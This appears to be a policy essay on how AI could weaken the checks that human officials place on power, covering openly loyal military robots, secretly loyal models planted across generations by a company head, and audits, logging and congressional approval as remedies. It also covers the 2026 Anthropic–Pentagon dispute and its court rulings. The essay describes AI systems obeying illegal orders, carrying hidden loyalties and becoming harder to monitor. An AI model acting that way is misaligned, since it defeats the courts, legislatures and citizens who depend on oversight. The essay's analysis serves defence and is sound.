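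The simplest route is to make machines openly loyal to one leader, which can begin without a plot. In one scenario, military officials buy robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority. When he later gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out. Clearer instructions would help, but they are hard to write because leaders have legitimate authority, and in a constitutional crisis a court and a president may disagree about what the law is.

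An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for somebody else. Davidson and colleagues think the head of a leading AI company is the person most likely to arrange this. Once AI systems do the company's research, its head could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal, and each generation could do the same to its successor. By the time an army tested a model it wanted to buy, the loyalty might be several generations old. By 2025 researchers had trained models that deceive users about their intentions, but the deception was crude and took a lot of work by people who might reveal it.

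The remaining route to a coup is exclusive access to the most capable systems. Limits on who may use those systems would make this more likely. A small group could use them to hack an army's robots, or to design weapons without employing engineers who might report them. It could also ask them for political advice on getting around constitutional safeguards. A coup would not need a fully automated army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

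These scenarios concern systems that did not exist in 2025, so the report contains arguments about what could happen but no measurements. The open-loyalty route is the best supported, since leaders have always wanted obedient staff. The hidden-loyalty route depends on whether people can plant a secret loyalty more easily than auditors can find it. Davidson and colleagues accept that detection will improve too, but worry mainly that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they audit.

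### Ten commanders

Replacing military commanders with AI models could weaken this check even if each model is as likely to obey an order as the person it replaces. Suppose a coup needs ten units, and each commander independently has an 80 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If copies of one AI model replace some of the commanders, and each copy is also 80 per cent likely to obey, the copies will probably all respond to the same order in the same way, so they count as a single decision.

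| Who commands the ten units | Chance that all ten obey |
|---|---|
| Ten people | 11 per cent |
| Models from five suppliers, each running two units | 33 per cent |
| Five people, and one model running the other five units | 26 per cent |
| One model running all ten | 80 per cent |

The check weakens even when no model is more obedient than the person it replaced. It also weakens when only half the commanders have been replaced, so a government can escape much of the check long before replacing them all.

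Real commanders watch one another rather than deciding independently, and those who expect the coup to succeed may join it. Obedient machines in a few units could therefore lead people in the others to join. But if one model ran all ten units and developers had built it to refuse an illegal order 95 per cent of the time, the chance of obedience would be 5 per cent, lower than with ten people. Automation can strengthen the check, but the check then depends on whoever decides what the model will refuse.

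### Old remedies and new ones

Several remedies that Davidson and colleagues propose are general safeguards. No single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, just as many organisations require two signatures on a large payment. Armies should buy from several suppliers, which reduces the chance of obedience from 80 to 33 per cent in the table. AI companies should tell outsiders what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and should share the strongest capabilities with several independent bodies. Their security should be strong enough to stop their own executives from tampering with a model. Legislatures need their own technical staff.

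Other remedies apply only to AI. Developers would write rules into the documents that set out how a model should behave, such as requiring it to follow the law and refuse to help anyone plant a hidden loyalty. Independent teams would try to make the model break those rules. Auditors would look for hidden loyalties in the model, its training data and its training code. An army cannot inspect a colonel's mind this way, so the audits could provide a check that never existed for people.

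Neither group of remedies is enough alone. Buying from five suppliers doesn't limit the president's power if all five build models that do whatever the president says, and rules about when models should refuse achieve little if one person can rewrite them.

Forethought's 2026 article applies these ideas to the United States. It recommends logging all government use of AI, keeping the logs as federal records, and automatically reporting suspicious behaviour to a court or congressional committee. It would let whistleblowers in secret programmes speak to Congress and give the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, more capacity to examine military AI. For autonomous weapons, it suggests limits on how much force one person can command, approval by several people, and technical barriers to using the weapons in particular places. Congress could attach such measures to the defence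 and intelligence bills it has to pass every year.

The article presents auditing as promising, partly because AI systems, unlike officials, write out their reasoning. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so this advantage is shrinking. Logs of a system's actions would still be useful, but they would reveal less about why it took them.

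### Asking Congress first

LawAI's article starts from the fact that Congress cannot write a rule for every situation. Its author had earlier proposed requiring government AI systems to follow the law, but concedes that such systems could still exploit loopholes, which is legal. The article therefore proposes a further check, modelled on the Senate's power to approve senior officials. If a few systems will do the work of whole departments, choosing them matters at least as much as choosing the departments' heads.

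Congress would list sensitive uses, such as criminal investigation, domestic intelligence and deploying the military at home, and ban AI from them by default. Before using an AI system for one of these purposes, the president would have to describe to Congress the system, its safeguards, its test results and who could operate it. Congress could demand changes and would then pass or reject an ordinary law permitting that system. Narrow tools and testing would be permitted in advance. Officials who deliberately broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties, as would companies that knowingly helped them.

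The article gives the example of a system that combines data which agencies already hold lawfully, finds possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. It might catch thousands of criminals, but a government could also use it against political opponents and ignore its friends. Defendants rarely prove selective prosecution. Every step might be legal, so a rule that the system must follow the law would not stop this misuse.

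The obvious objection is that Congress is gridlocked and knows little about AI. The article suggests a new research office with staff for each party, but admits that this alone would not get Congress to act. Gridlock now lets the executive go ahead, but under the proposed default ban the executive would have to keep using people until Congress acted. That would protect liberty but make government less efficient, which could be a serious problem if a rival state faced no such delay.

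The scheme combines a general safeguard, the separation of powers, with a trigger for using it that is specific to AI.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A company that supplies AI might refuse government demands that an official once would have refused. The best test of this so far is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War.

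According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

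The two sides disagreed about how much protection existing law already gave. Anthropic told the department that AI changes surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave the example that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Two civil liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), also told a court that existing law was inadequate. On weapons, Amodei relied less on gaps in the law. He wrote that current AI was not reliable enough to choose targets alone, and that without proper oversight, autonomous weapons could not be trusted to show the judgement that troops show every day.

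The department's technology chief, Emil Michael, replied that the country already had "a robust set of laws about surveillance" and many regulations on autonomous weapons. He called it undemocratic for a company to add its own policies to what Congress had passed, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI use*. Just Security reports that he saw no need for further restrictions because, in his view, law and Pentagon policy already barred mass surveillance of Americans.

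Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) points out that if both uses are already illegal, a contract for "any lawful purpose" excludes them and the exceptions change nothing. Yet the two sides fought hard over the exceptions. Michael's own words suggest that the argument was at least partly about a practice the law allows. In a memo of 2 March he objected that Anthropic's terms would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law". SecurityWeek reports that he also complained that the company "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people", though Anthropic disputes parts of his account.

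The position on weapons is similar. Forethought's 2026 article notes that only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and that the department could rescind it at any time. A contract allowing any lawful use would then permit whatever the next directive permitted. Michael was right that Anthropic's exceptions went further than Congress had.

He also had a good argument about who should decide, since nobody elected Anthropic's executives. Michael said in a court declaration that the company told officials in December 2025 that they would have to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. Few governments would accept that in the middle of an operation. Anthropic has said that operational decisions belong to the military. Davidson and colleagues, who fear company heads as much as presidents, would presumably not want one company to decide alone what an army's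 systems refuse to do. But leaving the decision to Congress protects people only if Congress actually makes a decision.

### Two courts, two answers

On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without limits. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it. On 3 March Anthropic was formally designated a supply chain risk under two statutes.

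| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts | Sabotaging or subverting a system | Sabotaging or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

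In California, Judge Rita Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair process. She noted that the department kept negotiating after the designation and wrote on 4 March that the two sides were "very close". Michael's memo had warned of "hidden biases or backdoors", but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If every model might contain such flaws, auditing every supplier's models would protect better against hidden loyalties than excluding one supplier.

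In the other ruling, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude, within the meaning of the 2018 Act, when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, regardless of the company's motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

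For now the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in defence work. Lin's ruling against the wider boycott also stands. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Neither ruling depended on whether existing law sufficiently limits surveillance or autonomous weapons.

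### What a supplier's refusal is worth

General law protected Anthropic from punishment. Judge Lin blocked the government's measures within a month under free speech and procurement rules that are not specific to AI. Those rules could not make the department accept Anthropic's terms, and the company never asked for that.

The department could also switch to another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and SecurityWeek reports that Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the department's terms. Buying from several suppliers protects an army against one company's hidden loyalties, but it makes it easy to replace any company that refuses. Solving both problems requires a rule that binds every supplier.

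Suppliers may still have some influence. In July OpenAI said its contracts with the department did not allow mass domestic surveillance or the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the department accepted limits from one company much like those it had rejected from another, though the wording may differ.

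Contract terms are also hard to enforce. Lin found that Anthropic cannot see what the department asks Claude to do, and cannot alter or shut down a model after delivering it. If officials broke the terms, the company would probably learn of it only from an insider willing to talk. Training a model to refuse does not depend on informants. Under the Washington ruling, however, a supplier that does this can lose its defence work, even if its reasons are good. A company that builds a model to resist illegal orders may therefore need a statute requiring it to do so.

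The two disputed uses, surveillance and autonomous weapons, call for different laws. A technology-neutral rule could close the surveillance gap by requiring a warrant before the government buys people's records, whether AI or human staff then read them. The old law allowed such purchases partly because the government never had enough staff to read all the records. Autonomous weapons need a technology-specific rule because replacing soldiers could remove the protection of having people who might refuse an order.

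### How soon could the staff go?

The main reply is that governments will not replace their staff with AI soon. Davidson and colleagues say that all three of their routes need AI far more advanced than the systems of April 2025, and that full automation "won't happen overnight". Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions in general to adopt AI slowly. Armies have a particular reason for caution, since a faulty robot can kill soldiers on its own side.

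Slow adoption of AI gives legislators time, but the check that officials provide can weaken well before the last of them leaves. Michael told an industry audience that AI could let an analyst who reviews 1,000 satellite images review a million. At that rate, one analyst could do the work of a thousand, leaving far fewer people who might object. Surveillance and political prosecutions depend mostly on this kind of desk work, so the check on them will probably erode before the check on coups. Each remaining analyst would know more and could leak more, but the government could much more easily choose a few analysts for their loyalty.

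Hadshar considers general measures to strengthen checks and balances the most promising. They don't require anyone to predict how or when a would-be ruler will try to take power. Protected whistleblowers and a well-staffed Congress would restrain even a president who never used AI, and they would be harder to remove than one company's terms of service. Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader might dismantle many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but think government oversight is among those that no leader can remove alone.

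This is a good reason to begin with the general measures, but they do not fully meet the objection. A court that rules against a president relies on officials to carry out its order. If AI systems replace those officials and obey only the president, the court's order will not be carried out. At least one AI-specific rule therefore seems necessary: government systems must refuse clearly illegal orders, including orders to ignore a court. The general measures would protect that rule against a leader who wanted to change it.

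Forethought hoped in a 2026 article that the president's opponents might soon control Congress and be readier to supervise him. Democrats won both houses in November. Any statute they pass will still need either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house, so the article's suggestion of using the annual defence bill is probably the most practical.
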